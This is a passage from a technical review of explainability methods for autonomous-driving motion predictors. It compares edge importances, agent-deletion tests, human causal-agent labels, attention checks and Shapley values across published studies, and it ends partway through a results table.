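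Gaps may make the histories unlike the ones the model learned from, which could explain part of the loss of accuracy. Besides minADE, the published results include a figure labelled BC, presumably the loss of the route policy, which learns by behaviour cloning (imitating recorded drivers). It rises from 1.85 to 1.93 when only 5% of the time steps are missing, and then only to 1.96 when all of them are. We would expect a more gradual increase if it came mainly from lost information.

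Removing lanes seems to increase the error much less when the model is trained without them. *What-If Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Khandelwal, Qi and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of its graph-based predictor, WIMP, that had different inputs. With six modes on the Argoverse dataset, the average error was 0.75 m with both the map and the other road users, 0.85 m with only the map and 0.86 m with only the road users. Dropping either input increased the error by about 10 cm. These versions apparently trained without the missing input, so they could learn to make better use of the rest. The datasets also differ, since more than 80% of the Argoverse trajectories are straight. Still, the comparison suggests that XHGP's increase of 1.45 m comes partly from removing an input that the model had always had in training.

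*Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* also retrains its network after removing parts of the graph. Its error measure is the distance between the best mode's final position and the true one, plus a penalty for giving that mode a low probability. The paper reports an error of 2.23 for the full graph, 2.26 or 2.27 without one component, and 2.39 without all four. Small losses like these show that a retrained network can learn to replace a component, but not how much the original network relied on it.

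### Why an average cannot validate an edge

XHGP's edge importances also ranked lanes as the most influential nodes, but the large increase in error from hiding lanes may not confirm that ranking. Hiding a lane removes its messages from the encoder and also removes lane segments that XHGP needs to plan a route. The edge importances don't cover this later stage, which may account for most of the increase.

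For road users, the edges from pedestrians to vehicles and between vehicles were the most influential. Hiding all road users together cannot confirm this, because it doesn't separate the effect of pedestrians from that of vehicles, or the effect of one pedestrian from that of another.

The average also doesn't show how the effect varies between scenes. An increase of 0.11 m could mean that every forecast got worse by 11 cm, or that one in twenty got worse by 2.2 m and the rest stayed the same. In the second case, a few edges would be vital in a few scenes, and a picture highlighting them would be right even though road users hardly matter on average.

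Moreover, minADE measures only the mode closest to the recorded trajectory. Removing the pedestrian might change the most probable mode from "stop, then turn" to "turn at once". If the recorded driver stopped and another of the five modes still includes a stop, minADE would barely change, even though XHGP's edge importances usually explain the most probable mode.

Removing an agent or lane can move the forecast towards the recorded path as well as away from it. Jost and colleagues found that removing a single road user sometimes improves accuracy markedly, and that helpful and harmful contributions nearly cancel out on average. The average loss can therefore be small even when individual removals have large effects in either direction.

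### Masked lanes and inserted vehicles

An edge importance picture is meant to show what influenced the forecast in a particular scene, and editing individual scenes comes closer to testing this. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues masked lane segments along the path that the recorded vehicle later took. Masking one segment barely changed the forecasts, but masking several made them switch to other plausible routes where these existed.

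In one scene, all the predicted modes went straight after the turn's lanes were removed. In another, most forecasts slowed sharply and failed to follow the bend. Where the road allowed only one route, the forecasts changed only slightly and still obeyed the traffic rules, so the model could apparently infer the missing road from the vehicle's motion and the surrounding lanes.

A lane segment can be important even if masking it alone doesn't change the prediction. Each segment is only 20 m long, and its neighbours carry much of the same information about position and direction. Removing segments one at a time would probably give each a score near zero, even though the forecast gets much worse when several are removed together. Lanes therefore need to be tested in groups, such as all the segments of one turn.

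The researchers also edited the traffic in three scenes. In one, they changed a bicycle's path to cross the focal agent's and removed the car in front of the agent. In seven of the ten predicted modes, the agent then slowed drastically to let the bicycle pass, and in the other three it turned right. When they left the car in place, the predicted agent still slowed, but it followed the car and was less cautious. The car's presence weakened the response to the bicycle, an effect that a single importance score for the bicycle could not show.

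In the second scene, Carrasco Limeros and colleagues placed a stopped car in front of the focal agent. Most modes turned right instead of going straight, while the most probable one went straight at a much lower speed. They think this mode accounts for the possibility that the stopped car will drive off within the six seconds. One improbable mode left the road. In the third scene, they inserted a car into the centre of a roundabout, which made the left-turn mode disappear and a new right-turn mode appear.

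These edits show that XHGP can respond strongly to other road users, although hiding them barely affects its average error. They don't test the edge importances, because the researchers didn't compare the size of each change with the score on the corresponding edge. They also can't show how often the response is sensible, because the researchers chose only three scenes and didn't measure the movement.

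WIMP had allowed similar edits three years earlier because it bases each forecast on a single reference path through the lanes instead of the whole map. A planner can supply a different path to predict, for example, how another car would move if it turned left across the autonomous vehicle's route. On about 350 difficult scenes in which a vehicle turned or changed lane after driving straight, choosing the best reference path in hindsight lowered the average error from 1.62 m to 1.30 m, so the forecasts clearly depend on the path. But when a new path ran through other vehicles, WIMP predicted from the traffic and past motion instead.

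Khandelwal and colleagues also edited the traffic. When they placed a stopped vehicle just beyond a junction, blocking a right turn, the right-turn mode disappeared from the prediction. In another scene, they replaced the moving car ahead with a stopped one, and the final speed in a representative forecast fell from 10.3 m/s to 3.3 m/s. Replacing an agent can give a different result from deleting it. In this scene, deleting the car ahead would show what the model predicts on an open road rather than how it responds to an obstacle.

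They argue that sensible forecasts for extreme inputs indicate that the model has learned "a powerful causal representation of driving behavior". A few illustrated scenes are too little evidence for that, because a model could learn to brake behind stopped cars and still rely on parked cars to find the kerb.

### Searching for the type of edge that matters

Since XHGP has only five edge types, one could test every combination in each scene. *RACE* (Yao and Zhao, 2026) does this for networks that classify nodes. For each edge type and each combination of types, the method deletes all the edges and checks whether the predicted class changes. It returns the smallest set of types whose deletion changes the class, or reports that no such set exists. It then restores the deleted edges one at a time, keeping an edge restored only if the class stays changed, until it can restore no more.

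Testing every combination of K types takes $2^K$ runs, so XHGP, with five types, would need 32 per scene. Yao and Zhao's search over ten types took about 10 seconds. Unlike GNNExplainer's search, an exhaustive search has no random start, so it always gives the same answer for the same model. It also detects types whose effects cancel out, since some predictions changed when one set of types was removed but not when all types were.

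In the main tests, the method found a deletion of whole edge types that changed the predicted class for only 17% to 33% of predictions. It found none for the rest, presumably because the node's own features were often enough to determine the class. Something similar may happen in driving, where the focal agent's past motion bypasses the graph. In that case, a developer would learn more from a report that no deletion of edge types changes the forecast than from a picture that always highlights something.

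Yao and Zhao tested the method on graphs of papers and authors, not on traffic. Using it with XHGP would mean replacing the change of class with a movement of at least 2 m in a chosen mode. The result would still depend on how edges are removed. RACE sets the messages to zero without rescaling the attention weights, so a version that deleted the edges could identify a different type.

### Erasing objects from camera images

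Some newer driving models plan a path directly from camera images, so they have no list of agents to delete from. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) instead erased objects from the images given to Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model that combines images with language-based reasoning and outputs a path for the vehicle. For 210 nuScenes scenes, they used an image generator to remove one detected object at a time and fill the space with plausible background, producing about 3,000 edited images. They then measured the average distance between the paths planned before and after each edit.

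Erasing a bus moved the path by 0.66 m on average, a traffic light by 0.48 m and a car by 0.35 m. Red lights had a larger effect (0.76 m) than green ones (0.23 m). These averages are plausible, but in one scene a tennis racket ranked first, and the rankings within scenes were very unstable. When Panda and colleagues repeated the test with three random seeds, fewer than 6% of objects kept the same rank, and only about 40% of those in the top three stayed there.

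The model samples its paths at random, so some of this instability is probably noise. For half of the cars, erasing the car moved the path by between 0.05 m and 0.39 m, and random variation could easily reorder effects of that size. Rerunning the model on the unedited image would show how far the path moves by chance, and erasing a patch of empty road would show how much the editing itself contributes. The researchers also gave the model one still image and blanked out its other cameras, so its responses may differ from those in normal driving.

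The results are direct evidence that an object's influence on the plan is different from its effect on accuracy. Erasing an object brought the best path closer to the recorded one in 49.3% of cases. Among 360 objects with a large effect on the path, the correlation between the size of the effect and the change in error was only 0.03. Scoring objects by accuracy would therefore have been almost useless for identifying which of them influenced the plan.

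### Checking one scene at a time

To find out whether edge importances identify the road users that a forecast depends on, one can remove each road user in turn:

1. Choose a scene and one mode, and fix the model's random choices.
2. Rank the road users by the importance of their edges, including edges on indirect routes.
3. Rerun the model on the unchanged scene with different random choices and a different order of inputs, to see how far the forecast moves by chance.
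4. Delete one road user's node, measure how far the same mode moves, and put the node back. Repeat this for every road user. If the mode disappears, record that instead of measuring the distance to a different manoeuvre.
5. Compare the two rankings, and compare the effect of removing the top-ranked road user with that of removing one at random.

An invented result for four road users shows what the comparison can reveal:

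| Road user | Rank by edge importance | Movement after removal | Rank by movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parked car | 1 | 0.1 m | 3 |
| Pedestrian | 2 | 1.8 m | 1 |
| Oncoming car | 3 | 0.9 m | 2 |
| Second parked car | 4 | 0.0 m | 4 |

The rankings have a moderate Spearman's correlation of 0.4, but a random ordering of the four road users would do at least as well 37.5% of the time (9 of 24 possible orders). Removing the top-ranked car moves the forecast by only 0.1 m, while removing a road user at random moves it by 0.7 m on average. The explanation has failed in this scene, but judging the method fairly would require hundreds of scenes. Tests should also remove road users in pairs, or add them to an empty scene, to detect those that have interchangeable effects on the forecast.

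Several driving studies have done parts of this check. Hazard and colleagues removed highly ranked agents from nuPlan scenes, but their correlations compare agents of the same rank across scenes, and they do not report removing agents at random.

In *PlanT*, Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) indirectly tested the attention weights of a transformer that plans the autonomous vehicle's own path in the CARLA simulator. They let a separate rule-based driver see only the vehicle to which the transformer gave the most attention. This driver achieved 97% of its normal driving score, compared with 29% when it saw only the nearest vehicle. The attention weights evidently contain useful information about which vehicle to avoid. But the test measures their usefulness to another driver, and the transformer's own plan might not change if that vehicle were removed.

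Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) come closest to the full check in *Attention Is Not Relevance*. Using PlanT 2.0, a newer version of the planner, they removed each object in turn from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and recorded the change in planned speed and path. Reordering the inputs also altered the plan, so they counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the speed by more than 2 m/s or moved the path by more than 1.5 m on average. Changes from reordering stayed below these limits 99% of the time.

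They then ranked the objects by attention and selected those above the first sharp drop. For example, if the scores are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.10, and a drop must be at least twofold, the first two objects count as relevant. The table gives their results for attention summed over all layers. The first two columns use a low threshold for the drop, which finds the most relevant objects, and the last uses a high threshold, which gives the fewest false alarms.

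| Scene | Found, one relevant object | Found, two relevant objects | Correct when attention selects one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

Attention usually found the relevant object when there was only one, but it missed about half of them when there were two. Many of the objects it selected had little effect on the plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT 2.0 focuses on the vehicle ahead because it learned from a rule-based driver that sets its speed by that vehicle. Focusing on the vehicle ahead often finds the right object on a straight road, but it also selects a car that is too fast to matter. In one junction scene, attention selected a car leaving the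 junction and missed another crossing the planned path. Using attention from only the last layer, a common choice in displays, gave the worst results.

The study probably makes attention look somewhat worse than it is. It counts a change of 1.5 m/s as no effect, although that could matter to a planner. As the same researchers had argued a few months earlier, removing one object at a time also labels two cars irrelevant when either one would block a turn, so the test counts them as false alarms if attention selects them. The study also doesn't compare attention with random selection, which matters because being right 28% of the time is poor in a scene with three objects but much better than chance in a scene with twenty.

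Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested a planner in simulated traffic and compared removals with attention rather than learned edge masks. No published study appears to have run the whole check on a graph-based predictor of other road users, holding the mode fixed and using random removals for comparison. XHGP would be a practical place to start because its code is public and its graphs have at most about 100 nodes, so removing each road user in turn would take fewer than 100 extra runs per scene.

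## Do models depend on the agents that people judge relevant?

Motion predictors depend on the road users that people judge relevant, but also on many that people judge irrelevant. If edge importances highlight a parked car that no driver would care about, the explanation may therefore be faithful to a model that wrongly depends on that car. Measuring how far models depart from human judgment requires a record of which road users people consider relevant. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) collected one in *Causal Agents* and used it to decide which agents to delete.

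### Which agents did people call causal?

Roelofs and colleagues made the autonomous vehicle the focal agent in the validation scenes of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, because only that vehicle's cameras and laser scanners recorded each scene. Five people labelled each 20-second recording. They marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way, including those a driver would take into account because of what they were likely to do. An agent counted as causal if at least one of the five marked it.

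The rule is deliberately broad because the researchers planned to delete the agents that nobody had marked, and the deletion had to leave the correct trajectory unchanged. Wrongly marking a parked car does little harm, but missing a pedestrian who made the driver slow down would spoil the test. The instructions therefore told labellers to include an agent when in doubt.

Even so, only about 13% of agents were causal on average, and the share was below 30% in 93% of scenes. Causal agents were on average 28.4 m from the autonomous vehicle, compared with 49.4 m for all agents. Cyclists were the most likely to be causal, followed by vehicles and then pedestrians, perhaps because many vehicles are parked and many pedestrians stay on the sidewalk. All five labellers agreed on most of the causal agents, but 24% were marked by only one labeller.

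### Four deletions

Roelofs and colleagues made four altered versions of the scenes by deleting:

1. all non-causal agents;
2. a random selection of non-causal agents, as many as the scene has causal ones;
3. all stationary agents, such as parked cars, whether causal or not;
4. all causal agents.

If the labels are right, the first two deletions should leave the forecast unchanged. The random selection matters because 13% of agents are causal, so deleting all the non-causal agents removes six or seven times as many agents as deleting the causal ones.

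The researchers tested three predictors: MultiPath++, which includes a recurrent network, and two transformers, SceneTransformer and Wayformer. They trained six versions in total, some to predict only the autonomous vehicle and others to predict all agents. Each version produces six modes.

Since gains in some scenes can cancel out losses in others, the researchers took the absolute change in each of the n scenes before averaging:

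$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,\text{minADE}_i^{\text{deleted}} - \text{minADE}_i^{\text{original}}\,\big|$$

Deleting all non-causal agents raised Wayformer's average error by only 3%, from 0.393 m to 0.406 m, but the average absolute change in error was 0.101 m, or 26% of the original error.

### How much did the error change?

The last four columns give the average absolute change after each deletion. All figures are in metres.

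| Model version | Original minADE | Causal | All non-causal | Equal number of non-causal | Stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.153 | 0.141 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.043 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.042 | 0.054 |
| MultiPath++, all agents | 0.900 | 0.231 | 0.226 | 0.103 | 0.161 |
| SceneTransformer, all agents separately | 0.305 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
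| SceneTransformer, all agents jointly | 0.493 | 0.207 | 0.170 | 0.051 | 0.118 |
| Average | 0.453 | 0.145 | 0.131 | 0.051 | 0.089 |

Deleting all the non-causal agents changed the error by 25 to 38% of its original value, depending on the model. This is almost as much as the change from deleting the causal agents, but it involved removing far more road users. When equal numbers were deleted, the average change was 0.145 m for causal agents and 0.051 m for non-causal ones. The models evidently distinguish between the two groups to some extent. Part of the difference may be due to distance, because the causal agents were closer to the vehicle and the random selection didn't correct for that.

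In most scenes the error changed by no more than 0.1 m, but in a few it changed by over 1 m, sometimes by as much as 8 m.

Deleting agents also often reduced the error. For MultiPath++, the error fell in 43.0% of scenes when the non-causal agents were deleted and in 42.7% when the causal agents were deleted. Roelofs and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, since the recorded driver was responding to the causal agents and forecasts should usually be worse without them. However, these percentages count improvements of any size. If a deletion shifted the six modes slightly at random, the error would fall in about half of the scenes. The results were close to that for deleting as many non-causal agents as there were causal ones (49.6%) and for deleting stationary agents (51.0%).

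The absolute change can still understate how much a forecast depends on the deleted agents. If the best mode moves from 1 m left of the recorded path to 1 m right of it, the forecast moves by 2 m but the error stays the same. The researchers therefore also divided the ground into half-metre squares and compared the squares that the six trajectories crossed before and after deletion. This measure ignores speed and probability, but it doesn't depend on the recorded path. Deleting an equal number of non-causal agents again had the least effect, and the other two label-based deletions had a much larger effect.

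### Why would a forecast depend on a parked car?

One of the four hypotheses Roelofs and colleagues offer is overfitting, in which a model learns coincidences in its training data, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. They trained a MultiPath++ model for a million steps, although it had begun to overfit after 210,000. In one scene, the overfitted model's most probable trajectory slowed down for no reason when the non-causal agents were removed and the road became emptier. Training on more data reduced the problem. The absolute change fell from 37% of the original error with a tenth of the data to 25% with all of it.

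Another hypothesis is distribution shift, because scenes with few agents may be rare in the training data. The models' errors did change more when deletion removed a larger share of the agents.

The models may also use other agents to infer where a vehicle can drive, even though all of them receive a detailed map. In one scene, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road after the non-causal agents were removed. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues suspected that XHGP uses road users in this way because its map lacks kerbs. If models with detailed maps do the same, adding kerbs to XHGP's map may not be enough to prevent this.

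The evidence for this hypothesis comes from selected scenes, and the results for stationary agents don't clearly support it. Deleting these agents slightly lowered the average error of all three SceneTransformer versions, from 0.493 m to 0.462 m in the joint version. If SceneTransformer was using parked cars to find the road, doing so did not make its forecasts more accurate overall.

A predictor has only six modes, and the last hypothesis is that the surrounding agents affect which manoeuvres those modes cover. Training for a low minADE doesn't guarantee variety, so several modes may follow the same route at different speeds while another plausible route has none. Some of the largest failures were of this kind. In one scene, SceneTransformer's modes included the right turn that the vehicle actually made until the non-causal agents were deleted.

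If a model uses parked cars to locate the road, it depends on them in ordinary traffic, and a faithful explanation should give their edges high importance scores. If it merely behaves erratically in nearly empty scenes, the deletion is weak evidence of what it used in the full scene.

### Objections to the labels and deletions

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object that people judged the agents individually but the test deletes them as a group. If the deleted agents are interchangeable, like the two pedestrians on the crossing, a model is right to predict faster driving without them, but the test would count that change against it. Rahimi and colleagues found that in simulated crowds, removing more than two individually irrelevant neighbours often changed the focal pedestrian's behaviour.

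This objection is probably weaker for human labels. Roelofs and colleagues mention such a pair of pedestrians as a reason for using people instead of an algorithm that removes one agent at a time. Someone asked to mark every agent that influences the driver would presumably mark both pedestrians.

The labels miss indirect influence. If the autonomous vehicle is behind a queue of five cars, the instructions call for labeling only the nearest one as relevant, although braking by the car at the front could eventually affect the autonomous vehicle. Rahimi and colleagues describe a pedestrian who steps around an elderly person, which makes someone else slow down. Using such agents may improve a model's predictions, but the test would treat them as irrelevant.

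Jost and colleagues criticise the labels as subjective. Labellers did disagree, since some agents were chosen by only one of them, but the labelling rule counts even these doubtful agents as causal. Disagreement therefore makes the causal group less distinctive without adding many relevant agents to the non-causal group.

A bigger problem is that deleting agents creates unusual scenes, and a newer benchmark based on the labels does not solve this. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) took about 45,000 Waymo scenes and held back the 15% with the most non-causal agents. They trained four transformers on most of the remaining scenes, then deleted the non-causal agents from the held-back scenes and tested the models on them. The average minADE was 23 to 35% higher than on ordinary validation scenes.

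These percentages resemble the earlier 25 to 38%, but they measure the rise in average error, which was only 2 to 8% in the 2022 study. Deletion can't account for all of the rise, because the error of a simple model given neither the map nor other agents also increased by 6%. The held-back scenes must therefore be somewhat harder to predict even without deletion. Running the four transformers on the same scenes with all agents present would show how much deletion contributes.

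Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues point out in *Curb Your Attention* (2024) that a model could also pass the test perfectly by ignoring all its neighbours. A forecast that stays stable when irrelevant agents are deleted is therefore a good sign only if the model still responds to relevant ones. By one measure, Wayformer's forecasts moved the least when non-causal agents were removed, but they also moved the least when causal agents were removed.

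### Simulating the same scene twice

In real traffic, nobody can observe what a driver would have done if a pedestrian had been absent. Rahimi and colleagues therefore simulated pairs of scenes with ORCA, a program that steers pedestrians towards their goals while avoiding collisions. Each pedestrian reacts only to neighbours who are close by and within a 210° field of view. The researchers ran each scene with everyone present, then again without neighbour i. The effect of that neighbour is

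$$\mathcal{E}_i = \lVert y_{\varnothing} - y_i \rVert$$

where $y_{\varnothing}$ is the focal pedestrian's path in the full scene, $y_i$ is the path without the neighbour, and the bars stand for the average distance between the two. They sorted neighbours by this effect (the distances are apparently in metres) and by whether the focal pedestrian ever saw them:

| Influence | Effect on the path | Visible to the focal pedestrian |
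|---|---|---|
| Absent | Below 0.02 | Either |
| Direct | Above 0.1 | At one or more time steps |
| Indirect | Above 0.1 | Never |

They then measured how far a predictor's forecast moved when the same neighbour was missing. With $\hat{\mathcal{E}}_i$ as this movement and K as the number of neighbours, the average causal error is

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big|\hat{\mathcal{E}}_i - \mathcal{E}_i\big|$$

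Across six predictors, this error ranged from 0.024 to 0.049 for neighbours with no influence, 0.330 to 0.723 for those with a direct influence and 0.354 to 0.724 for those with an indirect influence. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that recent models handle irrelevant neighbours fairly well, and that their main weakness is underestimating the influence of relevant ones, especially when it is indirect. When they plotted the estimates of one predictor, AutoBots, against the true effects, most of the estimates were too low.

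Irrelevant neighbours have a true effect below 0.02 by definition, so a model that ignored all neighbours would have an error below 0.02 on them and beat all six predictors. The predictors' small error here is therefore less impressive than it looks, but it does show that removing one such neighbour moved the forecast by less than 0.07 on average.

This is compatible with the results on Waymo scenes. A model may depend only slightly on each irrelevant agent, yet its forecast may change considerably when many of them are removed at once. Scores for single edges could then miss the combined effect of a row of parked cars, as they can with lane segments.

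Predictors that forecast accurately did not always estimate causal effects accurately. The predictor with the lowest forecasting error (0.237) had the highest causal errors for both direct and indirect influence, while the one with the lowest causal errors had a higher forecasting error (0.307).

The simulated scenes differ greatly from traffic. They contain about 13 pedestrians in an open area, and on average more than eight of them directly influence the focal pedestrian. The scenes have no lanes or parked cars, so the pairs can't show whether a driving model uses parked cars to find the road. Rahimi and colleagues also acknowledge that restricting the field of view may produce unnatural paths.

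### Newer predictors and other uses of the labels

Jost and colleagues repeated the deletions with two newer transformers, MTR and EDA. Deleting the causal agents changed the error by 61.7% of its original value for MTR and 72.7% for EDA, while deleting the non-causal agents changed it by 12.7% and 17.0%. These gaps are much wider than the one for MultiPath++ in 2022, where the figures were 41% and 37%, so newer models may be better at distinguishing relevant agents from irrelevant ones.

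The size of the advantage is uncertain because results for the same model vary between studies. Ahmadi and colleagues found that deleting the non-causal agents changed MTR's error by 19.5% or 21.5%, depending on which agents it had to predict. The error of their own model, which was trained to attend to only a few agents, changed by 9.4 to 16.0%. Depending on relevant agents also does not necessarily make a model more accurate. When Jost and colleagues compared the labels with Shapley values, causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to improve MTR's accuracy.

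Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, used the labels to test a traffic simulator, a model that normally controls every vehicle in a scene. They forced the autonomous vehicle to repeat its recorded path and measured how much this changed the realism of the other road users' behaviour. On a combined realism score, the average change was 0.042 for the causal agents and 0.025 for the agents that the standard benchmark evaluates. The labellers had judged which agents influence the autonomous vehicle, but this test measures the vehicle's influence on the agents. Schofield and colleagues think influence is usually mutual, though the causal agents' closeness to the vehicle could also explain part of the difference.

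### What an edge to an irrelevant-looking agent can mean

Ahmadi and colleagues compared human labels of causal agents with the connections that their model learns between agents, using the area under the precision–recall curve. This score is 1 if every causal agent ranks above every non-causal one. Two versions of the model scored 0.348 and 0.373. A random ranking would score about 0.13 if 13% of the agents compared were causal, so the model's connections agree with human judgement better than chance but far from perfectly.

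That doesn't make the connections unfaithful. The model uses them to block information from agents it rates as irrelevant, so they may describe its behaviour well even where people disagree. To find out, one has to remove the agent and see whether the forecast moves:

| People judge the agent | Removing it moves the forecast | A high importance score is |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Yes | Faithful and plausible |
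| Irrelevant | Yes | Faithful, and may reveal a flaw in the model |
| Relevant | No | Plausible but probably unfaithful |
| Irrelevant | No | Probably unfaithful, and looks wrong |

The answers in the last two rows are uncertain because another agent may have the same effect as the one removed.

Lusvarghi and colleagues describe a car that people judge relevant but that has no effect on the planned path of an automated vehicle. The vehicle, controlled by the open-source driving software Autoware, approaches a junction at 50 km/h, and the car stops to let it pass. Adding this car to an otherwise empty scene moved the planned path by 0 m, whereas adding a car that turned across the junction moved it by 6.1 m. An existing dataset labelled by people marks the waiting car as relevant. They attribute this to a mismatch between human common sense and the vehicle's decisions.

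However, they had given the planner the other car's actual future path, so its plan could rely on the car waiting. Neither a person watching the scene nor a motion predictor would have that information. The label may therefore be a sensible judgement about risk, even though it is wrong about this planner.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez argue more generally that human labels can't reliably show how much an object affects a model's output. Once a removal test has shown what a forecast depends on, the labels help a developer decide whether the model should depend on it.

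## How much does each neighbouring agent contribute to accuracy?

Deleting road users one at a time does not show how much each contributes when two of them have the same effect. In the earlier example, either of the two pedestrians on the crossing is enough for the model to predict a stop. Deleting one leaves the forecast unchanged, so each scores zero, but deleting both moves it by 3 m. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, give each pedestrian half of this effect.

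Two studies have used Shapley values to measure how much neighbouring agents help motion predictors. One found that neighbours contribute almost nothing to accuracy on nuScenes, and the other found that some neighbours improve accuracy while many reduce it. Both measure contributions to the model's error, so their results do not directly show what the forecast depends on.

### Dividing a joint effect

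Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, recommend Shapley values because they are calculated over every subset of the inputs. Shapley values therefore credit both inputs that duplicate each other and inputs that matter only in combination.

Let N be the set of n road users around the focal agent, and let v(S) be the result when only those in the subset S are present. The Shapley value of road user i is

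$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the change when i joins the road users in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly those road users come before i if everyone enters the scene in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change when i enters, over all possible orders.

For the two pedestrians, let v be the distance between the forecast and the one for an empty crossing. It is 0 m with nobody there, and 3 m with either pedestrian or both. There are only two orders:

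| Order of entry | Change from the first pedestrian | Change from the second pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 3 m | 0 m |
| Second, then first | 0 m | 3 m |
| Average | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |

The formula gives the same answer. For the first pedestrian, both subsets have a weight of ½, so the value is ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 m. If we add a parked car that never changes the forecast, there are six orders, but the car gets 0 and each pedestrian still gets 1.5 m.

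Covert and colleagues list five properties that only this rule has in combination. The values add up to the total effect, here 3 m. Players that always make equal contributions get equal values, and a player that never changes the result gets zero. The other two properties concern comparing and combining different games.

Shapley values do not reveal how road users combine, however. Take the earlier case of an oncoming car that matters only when a parked van blocks half the road. If waiting moves the forecast by 3 m, the car and the van get 1.5 m each, just like the pedestrians:

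| Situation | Delete one from the full scene | Add one to an empty scene | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pedestrians, either is enough | 0 m | 3 m | 1.5 m |
| Oncoming car and parked van, both necessary | 3 m | 0 m | 1.5 m |

A developer would want all three figures, because 1.5 m alone doesn't show whether removing the road user makes no difference or a large one.

The exact calculation soon requires too many model runs as the number of neighbours grows. With 24 neighbours there are 2²⁴ subsets, or about 16.8 million, and each needs its own run. The usual solution is to sample random orders of the neighbours. For each order, a program starts with no neighbours, adds them one at a time and records the change in accuracy after each addition. One order takes 25 runs and gives one estimate of every neighbour's contribution, so 100 orders take 2,500 runs.

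The estimates have some random error. In each order, the first pedestrian contributes either 3 m or 0 m, so the standard error after 100 orders is 0.15 m. Halving it takes four times as many orders. Covert and colleagues show that one can estimate this error during sampling and stop once it is small compared with the differences between the values.

### The forecast or its error?

The result v can be any quantity that depends on the model's output. If v measures how far the forecast moves, the Shapley values explain the forecast. Both studies instead use v to measure the forecast's error, which requires knowing what actually happened. Researchers can therefore calculate these values for recorded traffic, but not in a vehicle while it is driving.

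The two choices can give quite different answers. Suppose that the pedestrians make the model predict a final position 3 m short of the one it would predict without them. The table gives each pedestrian's Shapley value for three possible recordings:

| Where the recorded car ended up | Error without pedestrians | Error with pedestrians | Value for the forecast | Value for the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
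| Where the full forecast put it | 3 m | 0 m | 1.5 m | −1.5 m |
| Halfway between the two forecasts | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 0 m |
| Where the forecast without pedestrians put it | 0 m | 3 m | 1.5 m | +1.5 m |

The model does the same thing in all three cases, but judged by the error, the pedestrians are helpful, irrelevant or harmful depending on what the driver did. Edge importance is meant to explain the forecast, so an error-based value of zero is not evidence that a high score on the pedestrians' edges is wrong. The two measures were almost unrelated in Panda and colleagues' camera experiments.

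One also has to decide what "absent" means. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of treating missing inputs. The first fills them in with values that are likely given the remaining inputs, which keeps the inputs realistic but can give credit to something the model never uses. In the paper's example, a model predicted deaths within five years without using body mass index, yet the index received some of the credit because it correlates with inputs the model does use. The second fills in the missing values independently of the remaining inputs. It gives credit only to inputs the model uses, but it may give the model impossible combinations of values.

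Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether one wants to explain the model or the world that produced the data. The driving studies remove neighbours entirely, so a neighbour that the model ignores gets a value of zero. But they measure error against a recorded future, so the values also depend on what happened on the road. They show which neighbours, as the model uses them, brought its forecast closer to what the driver did.

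### Neighbours on the road and on a basketball court

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) were the first to apply feature attribution to trajectory prediction, in *You Mostly Walk Alone*. They examined three predictors, Social-STGCNN, PECNet and Trajectron++, on two collections of pedestrian and campus recordings and on nuScenes. They also built Trajectron++Edge, a stronger version of Trajectron++ that learns a separate edge for each neighbour. The original merges all neighbours of one type before connecting them to the focal agent.

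Their Shapley values divide the credit for accuracy between the focal agent's own past and its neighbours. They remove the past by replacing it with that of a stationary road user. They remove a neighbour by cutting its edge to the focal agent, and treat this as equivalent to taking the neighbour out of the scene. That is reasonable for predictors that combine the neighbours' information in a single step, but in XHGP the neighbour's information could still reach the focal agent through a third road user.

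Most neighbours don't matter most of the time, so averaging over all of them would hide the few that do. Makansi and colleagues therefore take the most helpful neighbour in each scene and average its value over the scenes:

$$\text{social interaction score} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \phi_j\big]$$

A positive value means that the neighbour improves accuracy. As a control, they also add a road user taken at random from another scene or another moment. This road user did not affect the focal agent's movement, so its contribution should be close to zero.

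On all three benchmarks, the focal agent's past contributed the most by far, and the social interaction score was close to zero. The random intruder contributed almost as much as the real neighbours. On SportVU, a dataset of professional basketball games in which ten players constantly react to each other and the ball, the past still mattered most, but the neighbours contributed substantially, and much more than the intruder.

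Removing all the neighbours at once shows the same contrast. The table includes the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the recorded path. Unlike minADE, NLL accounts for all the modes and their probabilities.

| Dataset and model | minADE with neighbours | minADE without | NLL with neighbours | NLL without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, Trajectron++ | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
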